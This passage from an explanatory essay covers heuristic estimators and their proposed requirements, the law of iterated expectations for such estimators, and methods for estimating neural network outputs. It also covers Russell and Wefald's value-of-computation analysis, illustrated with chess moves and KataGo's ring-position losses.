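The same presumption can fail completely. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Yet the presumption gives the same first estimate for pairs that differ by 1 and predicts infinitely many of them with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities account for coincidences but not for the chance that someone has overlooked an argument. They accept that the estimates need not be calibrated.

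A heuristic estimator's chess scores would therefore not necessarily be more reliable than a calibrated engine's, but the estimator would have the advantage of responding to arguments immediately. If a player pointed out that the pawns are locked and no piece can get past them, its estimate of a win should fall, even without data on how similar positions turned out. A logical inductor could take a long time to give such an argument much weight, because similar arguments would first have to succeed.

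Christiano and colleagues list six requirements for a good estimator:

- It gives the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If it receives a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- It presumes independence when no argument suggests a connection.

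They know of no estimator that meets all six. One simple method applies the presumption at every step of a calculation with true-or-false values, as the product rule does in a game tree. It has the same weakness as the product rule. In their small example, two parts of the calculation share an input, and the method gives 30/64, or about 47%, when the correct probability is 25%.

Even an ideal estimator can become less accurate after seeing a valid argument. Suppose three unknown numbers are each set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the others are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate has moved away from it. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can use this to mislead. For example, a player who sees only the variations in which an attack succeeds may become more confident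 in it even if it loses.

### Estimators and their own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any calculations, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it to 90 again. After all twenty proofs, it reaches the correct answer, 78.

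Before the first proof, the estimator's best guess about its next estimate should be 90, which is a version of the martingale property. A second condition, *error orthogonality*, requires the error to be uncorrelated with any estimate the estimator makes from the same arguments or from fewer of them. This is close to Kosoy's requirement, except that the estimator itself estimates the correlation, whereas Kosoy measures it over a distribution of questions.

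An estimator could pass the first test by repeating its present estimate whenever it is asked about its future one. The paper therefore also considers measuring an estimator's errors over a known distribution, as Kosoy does. But it proves that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for a fairly simple problem, finding the average product of correlated bell-curve variables. *Research update*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit behind this work, rejects such accuracy as the right definition and leaves open what the right one is.

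More recent work has produced working estimators for narrower problems. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the *Matching Sampling Principle*, a conjecture about estimating the average output of a system such as a neural network. People usually estimate this average by sampling, which means running the system on many random inputs. The conjecture is that, for any network design and level of precision, a method that analyses the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks.

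*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives such a method for simple networks with random weights and many units in each layer. It is still unknown whether methods like it can match sampling for very deep or narrow networks. Trained networks are harder to analyse, and the paper suggests that doing so may require information about the training process. KataGo's error with rings arose in training, so a result about random weights does not help find it. For chess, a comparable method would estimate an engine's chance of winning from a position by analysing the engine and the rules, without playing any games.

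### When further calculation is worth its cost

We can also judge a score by the decisions it leads to, including the decision to stop thinking. I. J. Good called it *type II rationality* to maximize expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of thinking. By this standard, it is rational to guess the remote digit of π in Savage's example, because calculating it would cost more than the prize.

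Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to individual steps of a search around 1990. They defined the value of a calculation as the expected improvement in the move the program finally chooses, minus the expected loss from using the time. Suppose White can choose between move A, with an expected score of 0.60, move B with 0.55 and move C with 0.20. She can analyse one of them for another minute, but doing so lowers her expected score later in the game by 0.03.

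| Move to analyse | Possible new scores | Expected score of the best move afterwards | Value after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 or 0.57, equally likely | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.75 or 0.35, equally likely | 0.675 | +0.045 |
| C | 0.50 (40%) or 0 (60%) | 0.60 | −0.03 |

White should analyse B. If its score rises to 0.75 she plays it, and otherwise she plays A, so her expected score is (0.75 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.675. Analysing A or C would give her a better estimate of that move, but she would play A whatever she found. Analysing B raises her expected score by 0.075, so if using a minute would lower it by more than that, she should play A at once.

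By this standard, an inaccurate score does no harm if it leads to the same decision. If White overrates all three moves by 0.15, she still chooses correctly among them and still gains as much from analysing B. But suppose Black offers a draw, which is worth 0.50. White declines because she believes A is worth 0.60, when it is really worth 0.45. A player who uses an engine's scores to decide whether to accept a draw needs the scores to be accurate as well as correctly ordered.

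A program that judges the value of each calculation separately can stop too early. Suppose move A has a score of 0.60 and move B has a score of 0.50, and two independent checks could each raise or lower B's score by 0.08 with equal chances. One check can raise B's score only to 0.58, so it cannot change the choice and seems to have no value. Both checks together raise it to 0.66 a quarter of the time, and choosing B then gains 0.06, so the expected gain from doing both is 0.06 / 4 = 0.015, before accounting for the time they take.

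A program could compare whole sequences of calculations, but the comparison also takes time, and deciding how long to spend on it takes more. This is close to the paradox that Savage suspected. In practice, a program has to end this regress with a quick rule, such as an estimate of how much similar scores have changed in past searches.

Such a rule depends on the program's probabilities. Further searching can add at most one percentage point to a 99% chance of winning, so a program that relied on KataGo's estimates would have stopped early in the ring positions, where more searching could have saved the game. With ten million passes per move, which take more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo avoided defeat in 14 of 50 games against the adversary.
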